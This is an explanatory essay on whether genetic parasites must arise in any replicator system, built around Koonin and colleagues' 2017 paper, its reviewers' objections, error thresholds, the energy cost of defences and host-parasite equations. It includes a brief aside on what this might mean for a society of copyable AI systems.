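# Are genetic parasites inevitable in any system of replicators?

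## What is a genetic parasite, and what is said to be inevitable?

A genetic parasite is a piece of heritable material that relies on copying machinery supplied by a host and harms that host. Viruses are the best-known kind, but plasmids and transposons are also very common, and almost every organism carries genetic parasites of some sort. Eugene Koonin, an evolutionary biologist at the US National Institutes of Health, has argued in a series of papers since 2016 that parasites will appear wherever replicators evolve, not just in life on Earth, and that defences will contain them but never eliminate them. The central statement of this view is in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* (Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson, 2017). They tried to make the argument as general as possible, so the copying machinery in it may be a protein, an RNA molecule or, in theory, anything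 else that does the job.

### Replicators, hosts and three parasites

A replicator is anything whose copies inherit its variations. An RNA molecule is a replicator if a changed letter in its sequence also appears in its copies. A flame can light another flame, but it is not a replicator, because the new flame's colour depends on its fuel and not on the flame that lit it. Genomes and computer programs are replicators. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that natural selection is "substrate neutral", meaning that it works on any entity that meets its conditions, whatever the entity is made of.

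The replicase is the machinery that does the copying. In living cells it is an enzyme; in the hypothetical RNA world, before there were proteins, it would have been a catalytic RNA. The replicator that supplies the replicase is the host.

Phage lambda, a virus of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, has a genome of about 48,500 DNA letters. It has genes for a protein shell and for taking over the cell, but none for a DNA polymerase, the enzyme that builds new DNA, so it uses the bacterium's. In some infections, the cell fills with roughly a hundred new virus particles and bursts. In others, lambda's DNA inserts into the bacterial chromosome, and the cell copies it along with its own DNA for many generations, with almost no burden on the cell, until damage to the cell reactivates the virus.

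A plasmid is a small piece of DNA, usually a ring, that lives in a cell beside the chromosome. The F plasmid of *E. coli* is about 100,000 letters long and depends on the cell's enzymes to copy it. It also has genes for a thin tube that attaches to a neighbouring cell, and a copy of the plasmid then passes into that cell. Building the tube uses up some of the bacterium's materials, and certain viruses use the tube to infect the bacterium.

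A transposon is a stretch of DNA that can move, or send a copy of itself, to a new place in the genome. Alu, a human transposon about 300 letters long, has more than a million copies in each human genome, making up about a tenth of it. Alu codes for no protein. The enzyme that writes new copies of it into the DNA comes from a longer transposon, LINE-1, which in turn depends on the human cell. Alu is thus a parasite of a parasite. "Host" describes a role, and the same element can be a host to one partner and a parasite of another, as LINE-1 is. Yitzhak Pilpel, who reviewed the 2017 paper, asked whether its model could cover this kind of nesting, but Koonin and colleagues left it out to keep to the simplest case.

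A replicator's size has little to do with whether it is a genetic parasite. Viroids, naked rings of RNA that cause disease in plants, code for no proteins. The smallest have around 200 letters, which *Viroids and Viroid-like Circular RNAs* describes as close to the lower limit for any replicator. Some giant viruses have genomes of about 2.5 million letters, more than many bacteria, and include genes for parts of the machinery that builds proteins. Koonin and Krupovic (2026), in *Why did some viruses evolve to be giants while others did not?*, argue that these are still ordinary viruses that grew large by picking up genes from their hosts. They still need a cell for energy and for making proteins.

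Lambda and the F plasmid both pass between cells that are not parent and offspring, which biologists call horizontal transfer. It can also happen when a cell picks up loose DNA from its surroundings, sometimes from another species. Without horizontal transfer, a harmful element would tend to die out, since the lineages that carry it would do worse than those that do not. Jaime Iranzo, who worked with Koonin on the problem, told the science writer Lisa Zyga that the more an element harms its host, the more transfer it needs (Zyga, 2018, *How did genetic parasites overcome natural selection for billions of years?*). Viruses and many plasmids have their own means of transfer. Toxin-antitoxin modules, pairs of genes for a poison and its antidote, are carried by other mobile elements. Transposons do less harm and can make up their losses by multiplying inside the genome they already occupy.

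The harm to the host therefore varies widely. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* (Koonin, 2016) places the elements on a scale from those that replicate only when the host genome does, and do almost no harm, to viruses that multiply to huge numbers and kill the cell quickly. Most plasmids and transposons fall in between. An element can also move along the scale, as lambda does whenever it leaves dormancy. A few elements benefit their hosts, for example by keeping other viruses out, and are not strictly parasites while they do so.

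### How common they are

Papers on genetic parasites usually open with the ratio of virus particles to cells. In 2017, Koonin and colleagues put it at 10 to 100 in most environments, which now looks too high. Roux and Brum (2023), in *Counting dots or counting reads?*, found about 1,550 Google Scholar hits for statements of this sort and explained why the number is unreliable. Most of the counts come from staining a sample and counting glowing dots under a microscope. A dot may be a virus, a bubble of membrane containing DNA, or a mineral grain. Large viruses get mistaken for cells, and many RNA viruses hardly show up.

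The alternative is to sequence the DNA in a sample and compare the number of typical virus genes with the number of typical cell genes. This detects viruses dormant inside cells, but misses RNA viruses and often many of the free particles. *Megataxonomy and global ecology of the virosphere*, a 2024 review co-written by Koonin, reports an average of about 2 DNA viruses per microbe by this method, with 3 to 4 in water and close to 1 in samples from animals. Viruses probably still outnumber cells, but by less than the textbook figure.

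The 2017 paper reports that at least 50% of the DNA in vertebrate genomes, and up to 90% in plants, derives from mobile elements. *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* (Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues, 2018), whose authors include all three from the 2017 paper, gives "up to 50%" for mammals. The two figures do not fit together well, and "about half" is the safer reading for mammals. Most of the transposon copies in the human genome are also too damaged to move again, so they are evidence of past parasites more than of present ones.

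Some bacteria that live inside other organisms and have lost most of their genes seem to carry no genetic parasites, which makes them a useful test of any claim that such parasites are inevitable. Koonin and Krupovic now call these bacteria only a possible exception to the general rule.

Genetic parasites seem to have arisen many times. Koonin and Krupovic point out that no gene is common to all viruses, and that viruses fall into ten large groups with separate ancestries. This is better evidence for a general cause than any ratio of viruses to cells, although it still comes from one planet and one chemistry. Counting parasites cannot settle whether they were inevitable, because all known cells descend from one common ancestor, and the presence of parasites in nearly all of them could in principle go back to a single chance event.

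### Four claims in one word

"Inevitable" can mean that parasites arise, that they persist, that hosts cannot remove them, or that they do serious harm. Writers on the subject tend not to distinguish these claims. In *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites*, Spirov (2023) calls parasitism ubiquitous, inevitable and present from the first replicators, all in one sentence. But a parasite might arise many times and die out each time. It might persist only because its hosts never had much to gain from removing it. Hosts might be unable to remove a parasite and still suffer little, as with a lambda prophage that stays dormant. Harm can even make persistence less likely, since a parasite that kills every host has nothing left to copy it.

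The 2017 paper mainly argues that parasites arise. A host's genome needs instructions for the replicase and a signal that tells the replicase what to copy. A faulty copy can keep the signal but lose the instructions, and because it is shorter, it will be copied faster. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021), which Koonin co-authored, makes the same argument in terms of entropy, saying that a change to parasitism is likely because it increases disorder. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) proposes that the first genetic elements may have been selfish passengers in protocells, simple compartments that had their own chemistry but no genes. Parasitism would then be older than the host genome. Nobody can observe the events this model describes, but the case that parasites are inevitable does not depend on it.

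The 2017 paper also argues that parasites persist, because a defence good enough to shut out every parasite puts hosts at some disadvantage, and hosts that drop it will do better once the parasites have gone. But Berezovskaya and colleagues later analysed the equations of the 2017 model and found no state in which host and parasite coexist indefinitely. A weak parasite dies out, and a strong one destroys the hosts and then itself. To get lasting coexistence, they had to change the model so that the parasite's growth depended on the supply of hosts instead of on environmental resources. Persistence therefore depends on an assumption about how parasites live that isn't needed to argue that they arise.

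The main source for the claim that hosts cannot remove their parasites is *Inevitability of Genetic Parasites* (2016), by Iranzo, Puigbo and colleagues. They derived the lowest rate of horizontal transfer at which a parasite can persist, and estimated from the genomes of many bacteria and archaea that actual rates are mostly high enough. A microbe could in principle shut transfer down, but it would then lose its protection against Muller's ratchet, the irreversible build-up of harmful mutations in a finite population that exchanges no genes. Iranzo and colleagues conclude that parasites are "virtually inevitable in cellular organisms". The qualifier "virtually" is fair, because their argument covers microbes that need to exchange genes, and its last step is a hypothesis they tested by numerical calculation, not on living populations.

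The harm estimated in real microbes is far milder than the collapse that simple models predict. Iranzo and Koonin (2018), in *How genetic parasites persist despite the purge of natural selection*, combined models with genome comparisons to estimate how transposons, plasmids that spread by cell contact, dormant viruses and toxin-antitoxin modules affect the fitness of microbes. All were harmful on average over evolutionary time, so selection works against them, but horizontal transfer makes up for their loss. Microbial lineages have borne this kind of harm for billions of years. The collapse occurs in models of well-mixed populations, where every individual is equally likely to meet every other. Koonin's 2016 review describes such populations of replicators as generally doomed once cheaters appear, and names compartments, such as cells, as the way out.

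### Stable and unstable equilibria

The 2017 argument depends on the claim that parasite-free states are "evolutionarily unstable". An equilibrium is a state in which numbers stay constant because births and deaths balance. It is stable if a small disturbance dies away and unstable if the disturbance grows.

Suppose ten parasites enter a parasite-free population of a million hosts, and each leaves on average 0.9 copies in the next generation. The ten become 9, then 8.1, and after 22 generations the expected number is below one. The population returns to having no parasites, so its parasite-free state was stable. If each parasite instead leaves 1.1 copies on average, the ten become 11, then 12.1, then about 1,170 after fifty generations. After a hundred generations there would be about 138,000, but by then they are crowding the hosts and this calculation no longer applies. The parasite-free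 state was an equilibrium in this case too, because it would have lasted as long as no parasite arrived, but it was unstable.

Ten parasites could die out by chance even if each makes an average of 1.1 copies. The probability is about one in seven if the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution. But if copying errors keep producing new parasites, some will eventually survive and spread. This is why Koonin and colleagues can say that invasion is inevitable as long as new parasites emerge at any rate above zero.

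A state may also be evolutionarily unstable, meaning that it is stable today but can lose its stability with no push from outside. Suppose that a parasite leaves an average of 0.9 copies because the hosts have a defence, that it would leave 1.1 on an undefended host, and that the defence slows the hosts' own growth by one per cent. One host in a thousand lacks it. While there are no parasites, the undefended hosts gain one per cent on the rest in every generation, and after about 700 generations they are the majority. From then on, a parasite that meets hosts at random leaves slightly more than one copy on average, so the parasite-free state is no longer stable. After about 1,200 generations, fewer than one host in a hundred still has the defence, the average is close to 1.1, and the next ten parasites to appear will probably spread. This happens only if the defence slows growth and the parasites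 stay away long enough for selection to act on it. Koonin and colleagues include this slowing in their equations as a fixed coefficient. They do not include the length of the parasites' absence, but they say in the text that a defence lasts only if parasites invade regularly.

### How far the claim reaches

Eric van Nimwegen, another reviewer, agreed that states without parasites are very hard to stabilise but objected to any suggestion of a proof. He said Koonin and colleagues had not covered every conceivable system of replicators, and nature might contain some they had not imagined. He also pictured a lasting mixture in which hosts with perfect defences stay free of parasites permanently, while parasites persist in the population by living on hosts whose defences have failed. Koonin and colleagues saw no evidence that such a mixture was plausible. They conceded the larger point, saying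 they claimed neither universality nor a mathematical proof, only strong arguments about the most basic replicator system one can readily imagine. "Inevitable" in their title therefore means "to be expected, given these assumptions".

Whether parasites are inevitable among all replicators or only the simplest matters a good deal for artificial intelligence, because AI systems are programs whose copies inherit their differences. An AI civilization, meaning a large, lasting society made up mainly of copyable AI systems, might take the form of a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If parasites must arise among any replicators, copying would produce them even in a singleton that had no outside rivals and contained only copies of minds it trusted, however uniform those copies were at the start. If parasites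 arise only where copying makes errors, defence takes substantial resources, and nobody chooses what gets copied, then whether an AI civilization would have them depends on which of these conditions it would meet.

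## Why would a replicator give rise to its own parasites?

Koonin and colleagues begin with a single strand of genetic material and the replicase it encodes, which is about the simplest system that could evolve. The strand carries a replicase-encoding signal, which holds the instructions for the replicase, and a replicase-recognition signal, which is the pattern by which the replicase recognizes a strand to copy. In known organisms and viruses, the recognition signal is much shorter than a gene, and for some viruses a short stretch at the end of the genome is enough.

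The recognition signal helps only the strand that carries it. The encoding signal works through the replicase, which can copy any strand with the right recognition signal, whether or not that strand encoded the replicase. A strand that loses the encoding signal but keeps the recognition signal may therefore still be copied, as long as another strand supplies a replicase.

### How a deletion makes a parasite

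A replicator of 1,000 letters might have a recognition signal of 50 letters at one end and the instructions for its replicase in the other 950. If the replicase skips 500 letters of the instructions while copying it, the new strand makes no working replicase. Its recognition signal is intact, however, so the replicases of its neighbours will copy it. If a replicase adds letters at a steady speed, it copies this strand in half the time it takes to copy a full one. The parasite advantage q, the ratio of the parasite's copying rate to the host's, is then 2.

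Further deletions raise q until only the recognition signal remains and q is 20. While one host becomes two, such a parasite could double twenty times, to about a million, given enough replicase and raw material. It would soon run short of both, since a million strands of 50 letters use as much material as 50,000 hosts. The actual q would be below 20, because a replicase has to find and bind a strand before copying it, and this takes as long for a short strand as for a long one. If it takes as long as adding 100 letters, q falls to about 7.

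Many different deletions could turn a replicator into a parasite. There are 451,725 ways to cut one continuous piece out of a stretch of 950 letters. Most would disable the replicase, and all would leave the recognition signal intact. Koonin and colleagues modelled this step on the experiments of the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman, in which a viral RNA shrank over many rounds of copying in a test tube.

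Viruses produce such strands in infected cells too. A viral replicase sometimes detaches from its template and reattaches further along, skipping the stretch between. According to *Unexpected complexity in the interference activity*, most of the defective influenza RNAs that interfere with the normal virus have lost about 80 per cent of their interior but kept the signals needed for copying. Enteroviruses, the group that includes poliovirus, also produce shortened genomes in cell culture, and *Persistent Enterovirus Infection* attributes their faster copying to their shorter length. In an experiment described in *Experimental and mathematical insights on the interactions*, the yield of normal poliovirus fell a hundredfold when human cells received four genomes without shell genes for every normal one. A defective genome that could not replicate had no such effect.

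### The error threshold

A parasite can also be full-length, with a q of 1, because one wrong letter can disable the replicase but leave the recognition signal intact. Koonin and colleagues set this route aside, but it matters for how accurate copying has to be.

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the basic limit in 1971. Let u be the chance of an error at each letter, L the number of letters, and σ the number of times faster that the correct strand multiplies than its mutants. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, so the correct strand can hold its place only if

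σ(1 − u)^L > 1.

A replicator must copy itself accurately enough to keep its mutants from displacing it. For a strand of 1,000 letters whose copying advantage over its mutants, σ, is 10, the error rate per letter, u, has to be below 0.0023, or one error in about 430 letters. Koonin and colleagues assume that a replicator this accurate already exists. They say that how the first ones arose is still a daunting problem.

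The best laboratory candidate so far for a self-replicating RNA does not yet fully replicate itself. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes QT45, a 45-letter catalytic RNA that copies other RNAs. It can make its complementary strand and, in a separate reaction, a new copy of itself, each with a yield of about 0.2 per cent in 72 days. It got 94.1 per cent of the letters right in the complementary strand, and about one in nine finished strands had no errors. In the team's model, active molecules would make up less than half a per cent of a population at this accuracy, and about 12 per cent if accuracy rose to 97.4 per cent.

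That model uses how well each variant copies RNA as a stand-in for how fast the variant itself multiplies. This is reasonable if a strand benefits from its own copying. In an open mixture it does not, because QT45 binds templates by their general shape and needs no recognition sequence. It could copy almost any strand, as long as a short starter piece can pair with that strand. A broken QT45 would therefore be copied by its neighbours as readily as a working one.

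In Eigen's formula, this means that σ is 1, so no error rate above zero satisfies the condition. Working and broken strands multiply equally fast, but errors break working strands and hardly ever repair broken ones, so the working share keeps falling. If 1 per cent of copies come out broken, it falls to 37 per cent after a hundred rounds and to less than one in 20,000 after a thousand. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, reports the same result from models of well-mixed RNA: the replicases die out unless the error rate is exactly zero. When strands stay close to where they formed, working strands mostly copy their own relatives, and σ rises above 1 again. In one such model, replicases on a grid survived until about 14 per cent of copies were faulty. Higgs's result makes a stronger case for parasites than the 2017 paper does, because it holds even when parasites multiply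 no faster than working strands.

### The protected design

Koonin and colleagues find only one way to keep parasites out of their system. The replicase has to check the whole encoding sequence before it copies a strand, so that the two signals are the same. In the example, it would compare all 1,000 letters with some internal standard. A strand with a deletion anywhere would fail the check and not be copied.

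Yitzhak Pilpel, one of the paper's reviewers, suggested a simpler version, in which the recognition signal sits inside the gene for the replicase. Koonin and colleagues answered that an overlap is not enough. The example supports this, because if the 50 letters lie in the middle of the gene, a parasite can still drop everything on either side of them.

Poliovirus comes closer to full protection than Pilpel's version because its replicase is tied to the strand that encodes it, a mechanism the 2017 paper does not consider. The defective poliovirus genomes that spread have lost the genes for the shell and use shells encoded by other genomes, but they keep the whole region that encodes the copying machinery. According to *An efficient trans complementation system for in vivo replication*, they keep it because proteins made from one poliovirus genome are poor at rescuing another that lacks them.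 One of the RNA structures needed for copying also lies within that region, much as Pilpel imagined. A poliovirus genome without its replicase genes is therefore unlikely to become a parasite, although nothing checks its sequence letter by letter. The protection is incomplete because rescue is inefficient but still possible.

Another reviewer, Bojan Zagrovic, proposed a natural candidate for the fully protected design. Some evidence suggests that proteins bind weakly along the length of the RNA that encodes them. If an early replicase bound its own gene this way, the entire gene would have served as its recognition signal, and the advantage of telling hosts from parasites might have helped shape the genetic code. Koonin and colleagues found the idea interesting but too detailed for their model.

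They argue that the protected design cannot last, for two reasons. First, while there are no parasites, checking the other 950 letters gains the host nothing, and a variant that skips some of the checking will multiply slightly faster. Second, there is one way to check all 1,000 letters, but there are 1,000 ways to leave out one and 499,500 ways to leave out two, so mutation will tend to spread the population over the many slightly looser designs. Once the check is loose, parasites can exploit whatever it misses. Their advantage can be small at first, since a parasite that has lost a single letter in 1,000 has a q of 1.001.

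Koonin and colleagues say that looser replicases will arise because the system can evolve, but a replicase that rejects every variant removes most of that ability. A looser replicase needs a changed gene, and a replicase that checks everything will reject a strand with a changed gene. The mutant can leave descendants only if it makes its own replicase and that replicase accepts the change that produced it. For the same reason, the strict replicase could never improve, and it would probably lose in the end to replicators that could.

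Koonin and colleagues intend the same reasoning to cover defence systems in general. A defence that rejects everything except perfect copies of the host needs information about the whole host, so they treat it as equivalent to the protected design. They do not consider whether a short summary of the sequence would be enough, like a checksum in a computer.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument that parasites arise needs the following:

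1. Strands pass on their differences, and copying is accurate enough to stay clear of the error threshold.
2. Copying sometimes goes wrong, and some of the errors remove or disable the instructions for the replicase.
3. A replicase will copy strands other than the one that encoded it.
4. At least part of the instructions can disappear without spoiling the recognition signal.
5. Shorter strands multiply faster, or use less material.
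6. Materials are limited, so strands compete.
7. Selection is blind: nobody inspects the strands and decides which to copy.

The argument that a protected state decays needs three more:

8. Full protection costs the host something.
9. Mutation can reach a looser form of recognition that still works.
10. Parasites stay away long enough for the looser forms to take over, and the system as a whole survives in the meantime.

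Koonin and colleagues state most of these openly. They take the seventh for granted, as biologists reasonably do. The argument depends most on the third, but poliovirus shows that it can largely fail in a real replicator. The fifth applies better to bare strands than to cells. Copying DNA takes only about 2 per cent of a growing microbe's energy, according to *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, so a cell that halved its genome would save only about 1 per cent.

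### The appeal to thermodynamics

The 2017 paper uses physics to support several of these premises. It argues that copying must make errors because random fluctuations disturb every process at any temperature above absolute zero. It also argues that the protected design must decay because it is the most constrained arrangement possible, a state of minimum entropy, and under the third law of thermodynamics such a state is stable only at absolute zero. Protection, in turn, must use energy because handling information takes energy.

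In this argument, temperature means both ordinary heat and a quantity in a mathematical analogy between statistical physics and population genetics. In the analogy, chance matters more in small populations, as it does in hot systems, so absolute zero corresponds to an infinite population. Zagrovic complained that the paper switched between the two meanings. Koonin and colleagues kept both and connected them by adding that heat causes the copying errors and that the finite size of the population lets slightly harmful ones spread by chance.

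Eric van Nimwegen, the third reviewer, accepted the evolutionary reasoning but rejected nearly all of the physics. He regarded the likeness to population genetics as two subjects using similar mathematics. He also noted that the second law does not determine the direction of evolution, because replicators run on energy from outside. Koonin and colleagues replied that the replicator system changes slowly enough to count as close to equilibrium, and added that assumption to the paper. This does not answer the objection, because living cells stay in very improbable states for as long as they have food, and the second law does not determine when they must stop. Whether a protected replicator loosens depends on mutation and selection, which need a separate argument.

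### What it costs to check a genome

The claim about the energy a defence needs is more definite and can be quantified. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Koonin and colleagues reason that a defence must store what it has read to detect a missing part, then erase that memory before checking the next strand. If n bits distinguish host from parasite, each check releases at least n times kT ln 2 of heat.

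At 37 °C, kT ln 2 is about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million letters, and each holds at most two bits because there are four kinds of letter. A defence that read the whole genome into memory and then wiped it would erase 9.2 million bits, which takes at least 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Cells power most of their work with the molecule ATP. According to *Omnipresent Maxwell's demons orchestrate information management in living cells*, breaking down one ATP in *E. coli* releases about 20 kT, which would be enough to erase 29 bits. The whole check would therefore use about 320,000 ATP.

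A growing *E. coli* cell makes about 10.5 billion ATP per division, according to measurements that Martin (2026) uses in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* to argue against a rival accounting method. Estimates in that dispute range from 5.8 billion to about 40 billion. The check uses about one part in 33,000 of the cell's energy if the measured figure is right, and between one part in 18,000 and one part in 125,000 across the full range of estimates.

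This is small, but selection can still act on it. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* explains that chance outweighs differences in fitness below about 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective population size, a measure of how strongly chance affects a population. For bacteria, *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* uses an Nₑ of about 100 million, at which selection can just barely act on the fitness lost to one useless extra letter of DNA. If the fraction of fitness lost equals the share of energy spent, the loss from the check is about 3,000 times that limit. Koonin and colleagues are therefore right that an energy use near Landauer's minimum could matter to evolution.

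Selection against the check would be very slow, though. If parasites vanished, cells without the check would need about 230,000 generations to grow from one in a thousand to half the population, compared with about 700 in the earlier example of a defence that reduced fitness by 1 per cent. Saving one cell in 33,000 from a deadly parasite in each generation would be enough to offset the check's effect on fitness.

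Landauer's minimum is a larger share of the energy used by a bare replicator, which has no cell to maintain. In *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) found that bacteria copying DNA use about 165 times the minimum energy that any physical process would need to write the same sequence. If an early replicator used as much energy per letter as a modern cell, reading and wiping each letter once would therefore add at least 0.6 per cent to the energy needed to copy it.

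All these figures assume that the defence stores the entire sequence in memory and then erases it blindly, which the laws of physics do not require. In the general form set out by Kempes and colleagues, the minimum depends on how much a reset reduces uncertainty about the memory. Erasing a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, but the minimum for resetting a bit that is almost certainly 0 already is close to zero. A defence could compare each strand with a stored standard and record only the differences. If one strand in a million were a parasite, a record of whether each strand had passed would hold about 0.00002 bits of information per check. Landauer's minimum is therefore close to zero in a population without parasites, which is the case where the argument relies on it.

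*An Information-Thermodynamic Accounting Framework for Planetary Biosphere Productivity* (2025) notes that copying need not waste energy as heat, because the copy can retain the energy that went into it. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) uses kT ln 2 per bit as a floor for biochemical copying with reset steps, but not as an exact limit for every reversible device. Real enzymes are far from reversible, and building the proteins that real defences need takes far more energy than clearing any memory. Landauer's principle does not predict these energy requirements, which come from the chemistry of cells.

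### Van Nimwegen's other objections

Van Nimwegen thought the appeal to Landauer was misguided. Replicators live by turning energy into copies of themselves, so the fact that a defence uses energy is no argument against it. He suggested that evolution is closer to a race to use energy as fast as possible. Koonin and colleagues called that plainly false in its simplest form, since faster copying makes more errors and slow-growing strains often beat fast ones when each strain grows in its own patch. Neither general rule is needed here. Selection favours whatever leaves more surviving copies, and saving energy helps only when the saved energy goes into those copies.

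He also denied that errors are unavoidable in principle, because a replicator can use energy to copy more accurately. The physicist John Hopfield showed how, with a mechanism called kinetic proofreading. After choosing a letter, the enzyme uses energy for a further step, during which a wrong letter may still fall off. If each check lets through one wrong letter in a hundred, two independent checks let through one in ten thousand. Koonin and colleagues conceded the point and added the words "given a finite energy supply". This weakens their claim from a law that copying must make errors to an observation that no replicator has enough energy to copy perfectly.

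Van Nimwegen used *E. coli* as an example of how little burden accurate copying can impose. It makes about one error in a thousand divisions, and he doubted that selection would have pushed the rate so low if accuracy were a heavy burden. Lee, Popodi and colleagues (2012) support this figure in *Rate and molecular spectrum of spontaneous mutations in the bacterium Escherichia coli*. They followed the bacterium for thousands of generations and found about 0.001 mutations per genome per generation, which the BioNumbers database lists as 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per letter. Koonin and colleagues replied that more than three billion years of evolution had tuned the rate, partly under pressure from parasites. They added that accurate copying does not prevent the loss of whole genes, as in *Buchnera*, a relative of *E. coli* that lives inside insect cells and has a greatly reduced genome.

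The error rate of *E. coli* is not at a physical limit, since the single-celled *Tetrahymena* makes about 29 times fewer errors. Its rate is 7.6 × 10⁻¹² per letter per division, which *Paramecium Genetics, Genomics, and Evolution* gives as the lowest on record. Biologists disagree about what stops the rate from falling further. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists three influences: the harm done by bad mutations, the benefit of good ones, and the time and energy that accuracy takes. The drift-barrier hypothesis holds instead that selection keeps lowering the rate until the next improvement is too slight for selection to act on.

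There is some evidence for each view. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that microbes without one of their main repair systems quickly evolved lower error rates by other means, which suggests that greater accuracy is often easy to evolve. But *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* reports that an *E. coli* mutant with an unusually low error rate reached lower numbers than normal in dense cultures, which looks like a disadvantage of greater accuracy. Baehr and Call (2026) give both explanations in *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems*. Neither explanation leads to an error rate of zero, so the choice between them hardly matters for the question of parasites. At the *E. coli* rate, a billion dividing cells produce about a million new mutations in each generation.

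Another of van Nimwegen's objections concerned the decay of the protected design. Koonin and colleagues assume that a small mutation can turn one working replicator into another. Van Nimwegen wondered whether each working version might instead be surrounded only by useless sequences. He wrote of the sequences that encode the replicase, but Koonin and colleagues took this for a slip and answered about recognition signals, which are simple and tolerate change well. If he meant what he wrote, they did not answer his question, and a replicase that rejects every changed gene faces the same difficulty. Tests of QT45 partly answer it. Gianni and colleagues tested all of its single-letter changes and found that most were harmful, but one part of the molecule was more tolerant and a few changes improved its activity. Small replicases may therefore have few working neighbours, but QT45 is not completely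 isolated.

Koonin and colleagues saw no evidence for van Nimwegen's lasting mixture of perfectly defended and infected hosts. This is surprising, because research on phages, the viruses of bacteria, offers a good deal of such evidence. *Phenotypic Resistance and the Dynamics of Bacterial Escape from Phage Control* describes a model that has been standard for over half a century. In this model, if resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness, the population ends up as a mixture of resistant and sensitive cells, and the phage lives on the sensitive ones. Chaudhry, Pleška and colleagues (2018), in *Leaky resistance and the conditions for the existence of lytic bacteriophage*, note that phages in laboratory cultures usually persist even after resistant bacteria have taken over. Their explanation is that resistant cells keep turning back into sensitive ones.

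In a model of gut bacteria in *Enteric populations of Escherichia coli are likely to be resistant to phages*, the phage survived even when resistance did not reduce the bacteria's fitness, provided that at least one resistant cell in 10,000 became sensitive each hour. Resistance to one phage is much less than a perfect defence against every parasite, but the kind of mixture van Nimwegen had in mind does exist. This counts against the claim that strong defences must disappear, but it doesn't support the idea of a population without parasites, because the parasites persist in such a mixture.

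### The argument without the physics

Koonin and colleagues responded to van Nimwegen by changing "thermodynamic instability" to "evolutionary instability" in several places, including the title and abstract. The older phrase remains in the keywords, and the protected state is still described as thermodynamically unstable in the summary of the argument.

The argument that parasites arise is just as strong when it rests on biology instead of a law of physics. It requires copying errors, a replicase that copies other strands, and a recognition signal that can remain after a strand loses the instructions for making the replicase. Biologists have observed all three, and they act together in defective viruses. But the argument cannot be assumed to cover every possible replicator, as a law of physics would, because the error rates of enzymes and the resources needed to make proteins are facts about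 life on Earth.

The argument that protection decays is weakened more, because its premise that defence always lowers fitness now rests on biology alone. Without parasites, even a defence that did not lower fitness would eventually decay, because copying errors would damage it and selection would not remove the damaged versions. But the decay would be very slow. At the error rate of *E. coli*, a 1,000-letter defence gene would take about three million generations to pick up a single-letter change in half of all lineages, and many such changes would be harmless. At the error rate of *Tetrahymena*, it would take about 90 million. A protected state is therefore unstable in the strict sense either way, but it lasts for hundreds of generations if defence lowers fitness and for millions if it does not.

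## What do the equations of hosts and parasites show?

How long a parasite-free population lasts depends partly on what happens when a few parasites appear in it. In an appendix to the 2017 paper, Koonin and colleagues modelled this with two equations and concluded that a parasite-protected state is unstable. The reviewer, Yitzhak Pilpel, asked them to find every steady state of the equations and analyse its stability formally. They replied that their simpler analysis was enough for a toy model. Berezovskaya and colleagues did the formal analysis a year later and found that the parasite-free state is stable whenever the defence is strong enough and doesn't slow the hosts too much.

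### The 2017 model

The model follows the number of hosts, R, and the number of parasites, P. Both are single molecules, such as strands of RNA, and a folded host can serve as the replicase for another host. The numbers change at these rates:

dR/dt = R²/(1 + αe) × [1 − (R + P/q)/K] − e_R R

dP/dt = qRP/(1 + e) × [1 − (R + P/q)/K] − e_P P

The R² term arises because a host cannot copy itself, so one host has to act as the template and another as the replicase. Doubling the number of hosts makes such meetings four times as common, so each host is copied twice as often. A parasite also has to meet a host to be copied, which gives the RP term. There is no P² term because parasites cannot copy each other.

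The square bracket represents shared resources and shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the strands use up raw materials. A parasite is q times shorter than a host, so it uses 1/q units of resources where a host uses one, and its copying rate is multiplied by q. Copying stops when consumption reaches K, but a steady population stays below K because some copying has to continue to replace the strands that decay. The last term in each equation is decay, and its rates, e_R and e_P, are unrelated to the defence strength e.

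Defence divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + e and the host's by 1 + αe. If e is 4 and α is 0.1, parasites multiply at a fifth of their rate without defence, and hosts at 71 per cent of theirs. Koonin and colleagues take α to be above zero because of Landauer's principle, but the principle gives little support for this in a population without parasites. The formula is not based on how any real defence works. They told Pilpel that they had picked a simple, generic one in which a stronger defence slows both sides.

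Pilpel also noted that parasites in this model harm hosts only by using up resources, whereas a real virus may burst the cell. Koonin and colleagues answered that they had chosen the mildest case because it suits the first replicators.

### When a rare parasite dies out

Both equations contain the expression R[1 − (R + P/q)/K], here called φ, which measures how much copying the available replicases and resources allow. Each host is copied at the rate φ/(1 + αe) and decays at the rate e_R. Each parasite is copied at the rate qφ/(1 + e) and decays at the rate e_P.

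In a steady population without parasites, hosts copy exactly as fast as they decay, so φ equals e_R(1 + αe). A handful of parasites hardly changes this. Each of them therefore leaves copies at the rate q e_R(1 + αe)/(1 + e), and their numbers fall if this is less than e_P. Rearranged, the condition for keeping a rare parasite out is

q < (1 + e)e_P / ((1 + αe)e_R).

The result does not depend on K. Richer surroundings support more hosts, but in a steady population they also leave each host with fewer resources, and these two effects on φ cancel.

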